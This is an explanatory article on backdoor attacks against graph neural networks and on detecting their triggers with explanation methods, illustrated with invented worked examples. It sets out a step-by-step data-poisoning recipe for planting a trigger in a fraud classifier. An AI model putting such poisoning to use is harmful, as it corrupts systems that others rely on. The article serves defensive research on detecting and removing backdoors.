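# Using explanation methods to detect backdoor triggers in graph neural networks

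## Graph neural networks, backdoor triggers and the detection problem

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that classifies graphs or individual nodes by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Companies and laboratories use GNNs to recommend products, estimate travel times and look for new antibiotics. Like other neural networks, a GNN can carry a backdoor. An attacker who tampers with its training data can make it behave normally on ordinary graphs but give an answer the attacker chose (the target label) whenever a small planted pattern (the trigger) is present. Since 2022, researchers have tried to detect these triggers with explanation methods, which show what part of a graph drove a prediction. If a prediction depends almost entirely on one small, odd part, that part may be a trigger. Other researchers have used the same methods to hide triggers.

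### Graphs as data

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge means that one paper cites another. Each node usually has a list of numbers, called its features, which might encode an atom's chemical element or the words in a paper. A computer stores the graph as two tables. One has a row of features for each node. The other, the adjacency matrix, has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 everywhere else.

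The order of the rows in these tables is arbitrary, because atoms in a molecule have no first or last. The short survey *Everything is Connected* starts from the requirement that renumbering the nodes must not change any GNN's prediction. The lack of a natural order also means that a graph has no fixed position, like the top left corner of an image, where an attacker would place a trigger and a defender would look for one.

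GNNs meet the requirement by passing messages. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), a paper on predicting the properties of molecules, put the scheme in a general form that covers at least eight earlier models. In each round, every node v adds up messages from its neighbours w and then updates its own list of numbers, h(v):

m(v) = Σ M(h(v), h(w), e(v,w))

new h(v) = U(h(v), m(v))

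The sum runs over the neighbours of v, and e(v,w) holds any features of the edge, such as the type of bond. The model learns M and U during training.

A chain of four atoms, A–B–C–D, shows how information travels through a graph. A starts with the value 1 and the others with 0, and each round replaces every node's value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. After one round, A has 1/2, B has 1/3, and C and D still have 0. After two rounds, C has 1/9 and D still has 0. Each round carries information one edge further, so the output of a model with two rounds (two layers) for a given node depends only on what lies within two steps of that node.

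The next step depends on the task. In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node from that node's final numbers. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, did this for Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 links in which every paper belongs to one of seven classes. They trained a two-layer model on only 20 labelled papers per class, and the citations helped it classify the rest. In graph classification, there are many separate graphs, each with one label. The model first pools the numbers of all nodes into a single list (the read-out step), for instance by averaging them, and then classifies that list. MUTAG, a standard test set, holds 188 chemical compounds with about 18 atoms each, labelled by whether they cause mutations.

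In node classification, a trigger sits right next to the node it targets, and its messages arrive within a round or two. Khan, Miah and Bi (2026), in *BadImplant*, consider graph classification much harder to attack because the trigger has to shift an average over the whole graph. Most work on detecting triggers with explanations still concerns graph classification.

### A basic backdoor, step by step

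Graph data are laborious to collect, so people often train on datasets that a third party has published, and this gives the attacker an opening. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, described the attack that serves as the model case; the survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) lists theirs as the seminal paper. (Both they and Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, who posted two days later, describe their attack as the first on GNNs. Xi's group trains a second network to design a trigger for each graph.)

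One of Zhang's three datasets comes from Twitter. Each of its 1,481 graphs contains one user, the accounts that follow or are followed by that user, and the links among them. The model classifies the user as fake or genuine.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger size, 20% of the average number of nodes per graph, and a density, meaning the share of node pairs that have an edge between them, of 0.8. Twitter graphs average 63 nodes, so the trigger has 13. For each of the 78 pairs among them the attacker adds an edge with probability 0.8, which gives about 62 edges in a random arrangement.
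2. The attacker picks 5% of the training graphs, roughly 49 out of 987. In each one the attacker selects 13 nodes at random, wipes the edges among them and wires them up as the trigger instead. The number of nodes stays the same, and so do the edges to the rest of the graph.
3. The attacker changes the labels of these graphs to the target label, here "genuine".
4. The victim trains a GNN on the whole set in the ordinary way. The poisoned graphs have the trigger and the label in common, and the model learns to associate the two.
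5. Later the attacker plants the same trigger in the graph of a fake account, and the model classifies the account as genuine.

The attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's model. On Twitter the attack did about equally well against three different GNN designs.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, 5% in this case. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the backdoored model assigns to the target label. The clean accuracy drop is how much the backdoor lowers the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A careful attacker keeps this drop small, because a model that performs badly on ordinary data may never be used. Zhang's attack reached success rates of 0.78 on Bitcoin transactions, 0.82 on Twitter and 0.75 on COLLAB, a set of scientists' collaboration networks. Clean accuracy fell by two or three percentage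 points.

Attack success rates need a baseline, which Zhang and colleagues provide. On Twitter, a clean model gave the target label to 19% of the same test graphs without the trigger and 24% with it, so the backdoor accounts for most of the 82% success rate. The COLLAB result is less impressive because a clean model already gave the target label to 52% of the triggered graphs. The added edges caused errors, which tended to favour that class. Success rates from different papers are not always comparable, because the definition varies. Zhang and colleagues count only test graphs whose true label differs from the target, whereas Khan and colleagues add the trigger to every test graph, including those that already belong to the target class.

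One of Zhang's side experiments matters more for detection than the headline numbers. When the attacker drew a new random trigger for every graph, keeping only the size and density fixed, the success rate on Twitter was 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a single fixed trigger. The model had apparently learned a type of structure rather than one exact pattern, so a defender who recovers one trigger cannot find the rest by searching for copies of it. Triggers drawn from random-graph models that imitate natural networks worked less well, and Zhang's group suspects that the GNN has trouble telling them from ordinary structure.

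Most attacks on graph classification still replace part of a graph, according to Khan and colleagues. Their own attack instead attaches the trigger as extra nodes, leaves the original graph intact, and plants several triggers at once, each with a different target label. Other attacks change only node features. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) highlights this case because most existing defences are designed to detect irregular structure. In node classification, the attacker typically attaches a small subgraph to each chosen victim node. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use three trigger nodes per victim by default in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*.

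### The defender's two tasks

A defender can look for triggers before or after training. Before training, the defender filters the training set to remove poisoned graphs. The defender has every graph and label, can train as many trial models as needed, and can tolerate losing a few clean graphs by mistake. After training, the defender screens inputs to a model that is already in use and may well be backdoored. Inputs arrive one at a time without a true label, and the defender must decide whether each one contains a trigger before acting on the prediction. A false alarm at this stage affects someone's actual transaction or account. In both cases, the defender doesn't know the trigger or the target label.

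The main explanation-based detectors either screen inputs to a deployed model or filter a training set, and they differ in whether they require graphs known to be clean. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual [sic] Network by Explainability*, screen inputs to a deployed model. They assume the defender has a small set of clean graphs, which they use to set the score threshold for raising an alarm. Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, filter a training set and also rely on trusted clean graphs. Guan, Du and Liu (2023), in *XGBD*, filter a training set without trusted graphs, arguing that it is not always realistic to assume the defender has them.

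Requiring clean examples is a problem because a defender who downloads a dataset from a stranger has no obvious way to certify that part of it is clean. The examples that Downer and colleagues plot use 50 clean graphs each, which would be more than a quarter of a dataset the size of MUTAG (188 graphs). Without clean examples, however, the defender has to define in advance what counts as suspicious, and a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another.

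### Measuring a detector

Detectors make two kinds of mistake, and papers summarise them in different ways. Suppose a training set has 1,000 graphs, of which 50 carry a trigger, and a detector produces this invented result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the trigger | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean | 38 | 912 | 950 |

Precision is the share of flagged graphs that carry the trigger (40 of 78, or 0.51). Recall is the share of triggered graphs that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 0.80). The false positive rate is the share of clean graphs that it flags (38 of 950, or 0.04). Jiang and Li call the false positive rate the false rejection rate, and they use false acceptance rate for the share of triggered graphs that the detector misses (0.20 here).

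F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.625. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays near the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging every graph or only the most obvious one. F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of examined graphs that carry a trigger.

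Accuracy is a poor measure of detection performance. The detector in the table classifies 95.2% of the graphs correctly, but one that never flags anything would score 95.0%. Downer and colleagues criticize earlier work on explanation-based detectors for relying heavily on accuracy, and they report F1 instead.

All these figures depend on where the defender sets the threshold, but AUC, the area under the curve, does not. To compute it, one varies the threshold from strict to lenient, plots recall against the false positive rate, and measures the area under the resulting curve. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen triggered graph gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A good AUC means that a good threshold may exist, but the defender still has to find it.

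### Why inspecting the graphs fails

A person can often spot a relabelled image, such as a dog labelled as a cat, just by looking at it. Jiang and Li point out that most graphs cannot be checked this way. Nobody can tell from a drawing of 18 atoms and 20 bonds whether the label "mutagenic" is right. The trigger is also hard to see, since it can have any shape, size or density and sit anywhere in the graph. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary variation among graphs leads detectors both to flag unusual but innocent nodes and to miss subtle triggers.

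An obvious way to search for a trigger automatically is to look for a subgraph with unusually many edges. Zhang and colleagues tested this against their own attack by running an established dense-subgraph finder on graphs with a planted trigger. Even though they gave it the trigger's size, which a real defender would not know, the subgraph it returned matched the trigger in only 13% of cases on Bitcoin, 5% on Twitter and 2% on COLLAB. Downer and colleagues cite the highest of these figures as evidence that the approach is largely ineffective.

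When Zhang's group deleted the edges of whatever subgraph the search returned, the attack still succeeded 71% to 77% of the time, and accuracy on clean graphs fell from 0.69–0.75 to 0.53–0.59. The defence mostly removed edges that were not part of the trigger, probably because these graphs are already dense. In the average Twitter or COLLAB graph, about half of all node pairs have an edge, so there are probably natural clusters at least as tight as the trigger. The attacker can also use a sparser trigger, and the attack kept working when the trigger was sparser than the graphs around it.

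Zhang and colleagues had more success with a defence that does not look for the trigger. It makes 100 copies of the input graph, keeps a random 10% of the node pairs unchanged in each, erases any edges between the other pairs, and takes a majority vote over the model's predictions. If the trigger is small, most copies contain too little of it to affect the prediction. On the Twitter dataset, the defence cut the attack's success rate by 0.39 for triggers of 20% of the average graph size and lowered clean accuracy by 0.02. For triggers of 30%, it cut the success rate by less than 0.01. The method's mathematical guarantee covered only triggers below 10%, which is smaller than the attack's default.

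Downer and colleagues tabulated six published attacks and the defences that each attack's inventors had tested against it. Two attacks had been tested against no defence, and every defence tested against the other four had failed. The table slightly overstates the failure because it omits the partial success of Zhang's random copies. The inventors also chose which defences to test, and may have chosen weak ones. Still, defenders in 2024 had little that worked on the graph alone.

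The search for dense subgraphs failed because an attacker can easily change a trigger's density. It is harder to reduce the trigger's influence on the model. Jiang and Li argue that a trigger, whatever it looks like, must play an outsized part in the model's prediction, or the model would still predict correctly. This suggests examining the model instead of the graph, using an explainer, a method that scores nodes, edges or features by how much they drive one prediction.

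## How explainers find the part of a graph that drives a prediction

Most explainers take a trained model and one input graph and return a mask, which assigns importance values, usually between 0 and 1, to the graph's edges, nodes or features. The user then keeps the highest-scoring parts as an explanatory subgraph, the small part of the input treated as the reason for the prediction. The detectors use four explainers: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and integrated gradients.

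An invented graph with ten edges helps to compare explainers. Six nodes, A to F, form a ring, and the edge F–G connects the ring to a triangle of three more nodes, G, H and I. The triangle is the trigger, and a backdoored model gives this graph the target label with probability 0.96. A defender wants the explainer to return only the triangle's edges, G–H, G–I and H–I.

### GNNExplainer

Trying every set of edges is feasible for ten edges (1,024 sets) but not for the 73 edges of an average protein graph (about 10²² sets). Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, got around this by letting edges be partly present. Each edge e gets a value m(e) between 0 and 1, which multiplies the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix. The trained model stays fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the mask over 100 to 300 rounds to minimise

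−log P(original prediction | masked graph) + a × Σ m(e) + b × Σ H(m(e))

where H(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m).

The first term is the prediction loss, which is small when the masked graph still gets the original prediction. Minimizing it keeps the edges the model needs. The second is a size penalty, which grows with the number of edges kept. The third is an entropy penalty, which is highest when m is 0.5 and zero when m is 0 or 1, so it pushes each edge's m towards 0 or 1 without favouring either.

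The weight a on the size penalty matters a great deal. Suppose the invented model gives the target label with probability 0.94 when only the triangle remains, and 0.90 when only two of its edges remain. For masks of exactly 0 or 1 the entropy penalty vanishes, and the totals are:

| Edges kept | Prediction loss | Total, a = 0.0001 | Total, a = 0.005 | Total, a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.041 | **0.042** | 0.091 | 0.541 |
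| The triangle | 0.062 | 0.062 | **0.077** | 0.212 |
| Two triangle edges | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.115 | **0.205** |

The explainer returns the subgraph with the lowest total in each column. For the same model and input, it returns the whole graph under a light size penalty, the trigger under a moderate one, and only part of the trigger under a heavy one. Ying and colleagues used a size weight of 0.005. Downer and colleagues ran GNNExplainer on backdoored graphs with a size weight of 0.0001 and an entropy weight of 1.

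GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features. To remove a feature, it substitutes values drawn from the data rather than zero, because zero may be a meaningful value. GNNExplainer's objective is not convex, so gradient descent finds a local minimum, and a different random starting mask may lead to a different explanation.

### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer learns a new mask from scratch for every graph. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng et al., 2020) instead trains a second, small neural network to predict the mask. For each edge, this network takes the GNN's embeddings of the two end nodes and outputs a score ω. In node classification, it also takes the embedding of the node whose prediction is being explained, since an edge may matter for one node but not for another.

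During training, PGExplainer turns the scores into randomly sampled graphs. It draws a number ε between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes

m(e) = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the temperature τ is close to zero, m(e) is almost always near 0 or 1, and an edge with ω = 2 survives about 88% of the time. The sampling keeps the masked graphs close to real ones, in which an edge is either there or not, while the formula remains smooth enough for gradient descent. The training objective again rewards masked graphs that keep the original prediction, with penalties on size and entropy. Luo and colleagues also describe two optional penalties, one for exceeding a fixed edge budget and one for selecting an edge without its neighbours.

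The same small network serves every graph, so explaining a new one takes a single pass. Sharing the network could help a defender if many of the graphs used for training carry the trigger, because the network can learn to recognise it. It could hurt if few do, because the network then learns mostly from clean graphs. Each edge's score depends only on the numbers for its two end nodes. In the invented graph, if H and I have the same features, they end up with the same numbers, so G–H and G–I must get the same score.

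### SubgraphX

When edges are scored individually, the highest-scoring ones may be scattered over the graph. To avoid this, *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches directly for a connected subgraph. SubgraphX starts with the full graph and removes one node at a time, together with its edges. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps only the largest piece. It stops removing nodes when the number left reaches a limit set by the user.

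There are far too many paths to try them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from game-playing programs. At each step it chooses the removal with the highest value of

Q + λ × R × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this option)

R is the score of the subgraph left after the removal, and Q is the average score of the end points reached so far through that removal. The second term favours promising removals that the search has rarely tried. The search ends after 20 rounds in Yuan's experiments, and the best-scoring end point becomes the explanation.

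The score is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The candidate subgraph S counts as one player, and each nearby node counts as another. The score averages how much S adds to the predicted probability f over every coalition C of the other players:

score(S) = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [f(C with S) − f(C)]

where n is the number of players. In the invented graph, let S be the triangle, and let the model have one layer, so that F is the only node close enough to interact with it. There are two coalitions, the empty one and F alone, and each has weight 1/2. If the triangle raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.94 without F, and from 0.20 to 0.95 with F, its score is (0.84 + 0.75)/2, or 0.795. Larger neighbourhoods have too many coalitions to enumerate, so SubgraphX samples 100 of them.

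To leave a node out of a coalition, SubgraphX sets its features to zero and keeps its edges, because graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure. But a node with all-zero features is also unusual. In a molecule, it would be an atom of no element, which the model has never seen in training. GNNExplainer weakens edges instead, so the two methods measure the effects of different changes to the graph. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) examines this ambiguity in the scores that researchers use to judge explainers.

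Deleting SubgraphX's explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.55 on average across 50 molecules, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. This comparison somewhat favors SubgraphX because its Shapley score already measures how much the prediction falls without the subgraph. SubgraphX is also several times slower than GNNExplainer.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient shows how much a small change in one input would change the output, so it fails as a measure of importance when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. The same could happen in a backdoored model, because once the trigger has pushed the probability close to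 1, a small change to a trigger edge barely changes the output.

Integrated gradients solve this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the real input x:

importance of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example with the flat function, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The importance of x is therefore 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the importance values of all inputs add up to this change, F(x) − F(x′). In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

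To score edges, one can treat each edge's weight as an input and use a graph with all weights at zero as the baseline. All the weights then increase from zero at the same rate. If the invented model gives the target label with probability 0.30 when there are no edges, the ten importance values must add up to 0.66. Some may be negative, because an edge can count against the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, but the output for an edgeless graph may not be.

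They also tried integrated gradients on a GNN that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms received identical importance values although they were bonded to different atoms, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. The researchers had also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to this claim, and they prove uniqueness under four different sets of axioms.

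Jiang and Li get their masks from Captum, a software library in which integrated gradients are one of the main algorithms.

### From mask to subgraph

Suppose an explainer gives the invented graph this mask:

G–H 0.93, G–I 0.88, C–D 0.64, F–G 0.61, H–I 0.56, E–F 0.30, A–F 0.22, A–B 0.12, D–E 0.10, B–C 0.08

The mask is quite good. All three trigger edges are in the top five, and H–I ranks lower because the other two nearly suffice. But the subgraph that comes out of it depends on the rule for cutting it down:

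| Rule | Edges returned | Trigger edges | Clean edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of at least 0.7 | G–H, G–I | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Values of at least 0.5 | G–H, G–I, C–D, F–G, H–I | 3 of 3 | 2 |
| At least 0.5, largest connected piece | G–H, G–I, F–G, H–I | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Top three edges | G–H, G–I, C–D | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Top seven edges | the five above 0.5, E–F, A–F | 3 of 3 | 4 |

None of these rules returns exactly the trigger. Even a defender who knew that the trigger had three edges would select two of them and one clean edge.

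For graph classification, Ying and colleagues use the highest threshold at which the largest connected piece still reaches a chosen size. With a minimum of three edges, this rule returns G–H, G–I and F–G. It includes F–G, the bridge to the ring, instead of H–I, the third trigger edge, because F–G has a higher value and touches the other two edges.

SubgraphX chooses nodes rather than individual edges, and returns them with all the edges among them. With a limit of three nodes, it can return G, H and I, which form exactly the trigger. With a limit of two, it can return only one trigger edge. With a limit of six, seven candidates contain the whole triangle, and six of them also include one to three ring nodes. The method also suits the standard attack, in which the trigger replaces all the edges among its nodes, because choosing the right nodes also gives the right edges.

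Jiang and Li point out that any fixed cut-off will be wrong for some attacks, because a defender doesn't know the size of the trigger. It will delete too little of a large trigger, or delete clean structure along with a small one. They instead base the cut-off on the spread of the mask values, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. If 80 of 100 edges belong to the trigger, they share the influence and have similar values, but if only 10 do, those 10 stand out. The spread, limited to between 0 and 1, is the share of edges to treat as unimportant. For the mask above it is 0.69, so three of the ten edges count as important: G–H, G–I and C–D. This rule adapts to the trigger, but a clean graph whose prediction rests on many edges also has a flat mask, so the rule marks most of that graph as important.

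### Do explainers recover planted triggers?

The original tests of these explainers closely resemble a search for triggers. Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "house" patterns to a random network, trained a GNN to label nodes by their position in a house, and checked whether GNNExplainer picked out the house. It beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average over four such datasets. Luo and colleagues added a graph classification version, in which the class depends on whether the graph contains a house or a ring of five nodes. PGExplainer beat GNNExplainer by 24.7% on this test. In an example from the same kind of data, SubgraphX returned exactly the house.

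These results are encouraging for defenders, with the large reservation that Ying's and Luo's groups both set the subgraph to the true size of the pattern when drawing explanations. The percentages avoid this problem because they measure only how well the mask ranks the edges.

The evidence from real backdoors is mostly pictures of individual explanations. Guan and colleagues show SubgraphX explanations of backdoored MUTAG molecules that very closely match the triggers, which have three and four nodes. They take this as a sign that a backdoored model relies almost entirely on the trigger. Downer and colleagues show GNNExplainer's output on three datasets and conclude that it is unreliable. In their MUTAG example, the node mask kept only trigger nodes and the edge mask kept all six trigger edges. In the PROTEINS example, the explanation mixed trigger and clean parts. In the example from DBLP,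 a set of small citation graphs, it kept all the trigger nodes and some clean ones but missed most of the trigger edges. PGExplainer and Captum did no better than GNNExplainer.

The two groups agree on MUTAG, so part of the conflict may come from the data. Molecules are sparse, and in an average MUTAG graph only about 13% of node pairs share an edge. Four atoms all bonded to one another, the densest trigger that six edges can form, would stand out sharply there. In an average DBLP graph, about 40% of node pairs share an edge, so tight clusters are common and a trigger edge resembles many others. PROTEINS graphs are also sparse, but they are twice as large as MUTAG molecules, so more clean edges could end up in the explanation.

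The size limit explains part of the close match. Guan's group set it to four nodes for MUTAG, and their triggers had three or four, so SubgraphX could include at most one wrong node beside a complete three-node trigger. The match is still evidence that SubgraphX can locate a trigger, since a molecule of 18 atoms has dozens of connected four-node pieces and SubgraphX found the right one. It is much weaker evidence that SubgraphX can identify a trigger's boundaries. Guan's group don't rely on an exact match, and their detector adds the neighbouring nodes to each explanation in case part of the trigger is missing.

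Downer's settings have the opposite effect, because their size weight is fifty times smaller than the original. A penalty this light does little to remove clean edges that help the prediction even slightly, which could account for the mixture in PROTEINS. The missing edges in DBLP may have a different cause. GNNExplainer was fitting a node mask and an edge mask at the same time, so if the trigger's nodes are enough to produce the target label, the edge mask doesn't need to keep the trigger's edges. Neither group tested these possibilities. Testing them would require running both explainers on the same backdoored models with the same size limits, and reporting the share of trigger edges recovered over all the triggered graphs instead of showing a few chosen pictures.

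A deeper problem with using the planted trigger as the correct answer is that the model may not need all of it. Zhang's success with a new random trigger for every graph suggests that the model responds to a general type of structure. If so, part of a trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor. An explainer that returns only this part misses some of what the attacker planted but describes the model correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues say they worked from axioms because, when an explanation looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault.

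Explanations are harder to check on untampered data, because people disagree about what the right explanation is. Luo and colleagues, using a dataset of 4,337 molecules called MUTAG, criticise GNNExplainer for highlighting carbon rings, which occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules. Yuan and colleagues, using a smaller dataset also called MUTAG, count it as a success that SubgraphX highlights carbon rings.

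### Recent measurements of faithfulness

*Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) reports faithfulness to the model's behaviour (predictive faithfulness) separately from faithfulness to the known pattern (ground-truth faithfulness). *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes a more practical test. It trains new models guided by explanations from eight explainers, then compares their results on unfamiliar graphs with those of models guided by the true explanation.

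Explainers can fail badly outside the usual benchmarks. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) applied several of them to a GNN that analyses data from neutrino detectors, and tested how the predictions changed when the explanation was deleted or kept alone. None of the explainers produced subgraphs faithful enough to count as representative of the graph. GNNExplainer's mask could not single out the less relevant parts, so its explanations were too broad to be useful. On a backdoored graph, the same failure would leave a defender with a subgraph that contains the trigger but no way to locate it.

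*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) attributes part of the problem to edges that matter only in combination. It introduces an explainer that accounts for these joint effects and was more faithful than earlier ones on ten datasets, including MUTAG and PROTEINS. Triggers may well depend on such combinations, since the three edges of a triangle form the pattern only when they occur together. The paper also measures how much an explainer's faithfulness changes with the size of the explanation, which is useful to a defender who has to choose that size without knowing how large the trigger is.

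A detector can work without recovering the exact trigger, as long as some measurement of the explanation differs between triggered and clean graphs. An explanation that contains two of a trigger's three edges may be enough.

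## Scoring a graph by deleting its explanation

Jiang and Li measure how much a prediction depends on its explanation by running the model on two altered copies of the graph, one without the explanatory subgraph and one with only that subgraph. Their 2022 paper presents this as the first backdoor defence for GNNs, although Zhang and colleagues had tested a defence that used random copies of the graph two years earlier. Jiang and Li's method does seem to be the first defence built on an explainer.

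### Removal effect, retention effect and explainability score

Let f(G) be the probability the model gives to its own prediction for the graph G, and let S be the explanatory subgraph. Then

removal effect = f(G) − f(G without S)

retention effect = f(G) − f(S alone)

explainability score = removal effect − retention effect

All three use the class the model predicted for the full graph, even if the prediction changes afterwards. Many papers call the removal effect fidelity and the retention effect infidelity.

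Deleting a trigger that outweighs the evidence for the graph's true class should make the probability of the target label collapse, which gives a high removal effect. Keeping only the trigger also removes the evidence against the target label, so the probability should barely fall and the retention effect should be low. In a clean graph, several parts usually support the prediction together. Deleting one leaves the others, and one alone cannot replace them all. Two invented graphs show the difference:

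| | Full graph | Explanation deleted | Only explanation kept | Removal effect | Retention effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

The score is f(S alone) − f(G without S), because f(G) appears in both effects and cancels out. It compares the explanation with the rest of the graph and does not depend on how confident the model was on the full graph.

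The score also depends on how good the explainer is. If the model needs the whole trigger and the explainer returns half of it, neither half produces the target label, so both probabilities are low and the score is close to zero. A low score can therefore mean that no small part dominates the prediction, or that the explainer failed to find the part that does. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* uses the same difference, averaged over several explanation sizes, to grade explainers.

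### The alarm threshold

The defender scores every graph in a clean validation set and uses the highest score as the threshold. The defender then flags any new graph that scores at least as high.

This rule has a predictable false alarm rate. If a new clean graph is of the same kind as the n validation graphs, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, ignoring ties. The rule therefore has a 1/(n + 1) chance of wrongly flagging the new graph, which is about 2% with 50 validation graphs and about 5% with 20.

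Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) analyse this kind of argument in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* and warn that the false alarm rate holds only on average over many validation sets, whereas a defender has just one. The rate exceeds x if none of the n validation graphs scores in the top fraction x of clean scores, which happens with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. With 50 graphs, the chance of a false alarm rate above 5% is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

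The argument doesn't involve triggers, so it doesn't limit how many the detector misses. A larger validation set can only raise the highest clean score, which means fewer false alarms but more missed triggers. A single unusual clean graph can set the threshold. If a triggered graph with a score of 0.87 were in the validation set by mistake, the detector would miss every triggered graph that scored lower. Downer and colleagues measured the effect of such strict thresholds in their detector, which combines this score with six other measurements. Average F1 against Zhang's attack was 0.80 with thresholds at the 75th percentile of the clean values, and 0.39 with thresholds at the most extreme clean value.

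### How many edges to delete

Jiang and Li's rule keeps a fraction of the edges equal to the mask's standard deviation divided by its mean. A large trigger has a flat mask, so the rule deletes many edges.

Suppose a graph has 100 edges, and the explainer gives 0.9 to each trigger edge and 0.3 to every other edge. If the trigger has 80 edges, the spread is 0.24/0.78, or 0.31, and the rule deletes 69 edges. If the trigger has 10 edges, the spread is 0.18/0.36, or 0.50, and the rule deletes 50 edges. It correctly deletes fewer edges for the smaller trigger, but 40 of them are clean. A better explainer can make the result worse. If it gives the clean edges only 0.1, the spread for the small trigger is 0.24/0.18, or 1.33, and a program that caps the spread at 1 deletes nothing. The rule needs a minimum number of deletions, which Jiang and Li do not specify.

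The same rule affects detection, because the defender uses the trimmed mask to compute the score. Suppose the clean graph in the table has a flat mask with a spread of 0.2, so the rule treats 80% of its edges as the explanation. Those edges alone might give a probability of 0.88, and the remaining 20% might give 0.35. The score is then 0.53 instead of −0.08. Clean graphs with scattered evidence ought to score lowest, but this rule can raise their scores. If one is in the validation set, the threshold rises too.

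When the detector flags a graph, the defender deletes the edges that the rule marks as important, runs the model on what is left and uses the new prediction. A clean graph flagged by mistake therefore still gets a prediction. Jiang and Li argue that this prediction will usually remain correct, just as people still recognise a cat when something covers its ears. That is plausible if the defender deletes only a few edges, but the rule deletes the most edges where the evidence is most scattered.

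Deleting edges also leaves node features in place. *GInX-Eval* (2023) found that a GNN kept most of its predictive power on some real-world data after the graphs lost most of their edges, possibly because node and edge features mattered more than structure. A trigger made of node features could therefore survive the deletion.

### The 2022 experiments

Jiang and Li tested the defence on MUTAG, on AIDS (2,000 molecules, labelled by whether they act against HIV) and on Bitcoin transactions. They used two GNN designs, GraphConv and GIN, computed their masks with integrated gradients, and varied the trigger's size, its density and the poisoning rate. On MUTAG, with triggers 20% of the average graph size, a density of 0.8 and a poisoning rate of 5%, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 0.77 to 0.05. In some other settings, the rate fell to zero. On AIDS, with triggers of the same relative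 size, the defence lowered accuracy on clean graphs by 0.04.

These figures combine detection and repair, but they give a lower bound on the detection rate. The defence changes only the graphs it flags, so it must have flagged at least 72% of the triggered graphs on MUTAG. If the defence caused all of the accuracy loss on AIDS, it flagged at least 4% of the clean graphs there.

Most of the triggered graphs that the detector missed were sparse. Jiang and Li say this is because every edge matters in a sparse graph, so deleting edges does a lot of damage whether or not they belong to a trigger. The average AIDS molecule has about 16 atoms and 16 bonds, and deleting five bonds breaks it into at least five pieces. This can change the model's prediction for a clean molecule almost as easily as for a triggered one.

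The fragments also differ from the graphs the model was trained on. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that this distorts the model's output as a measure of a fragment's importance. A low probability may mean that the fragment holds no evidence, or only that the model was not trained on fragments of molecules.

The detector plausibly does worse on sparse graphs, but the number of triggers it missed in them is weak evidence of this. Two of the three datasets consist of molecules, which are nearly all sparse, so most of the triggers the detector caught were probably in sparse graphs too. Comparing the miss rates for sparse and dense graphs would show whether it does worse on sparse ones.

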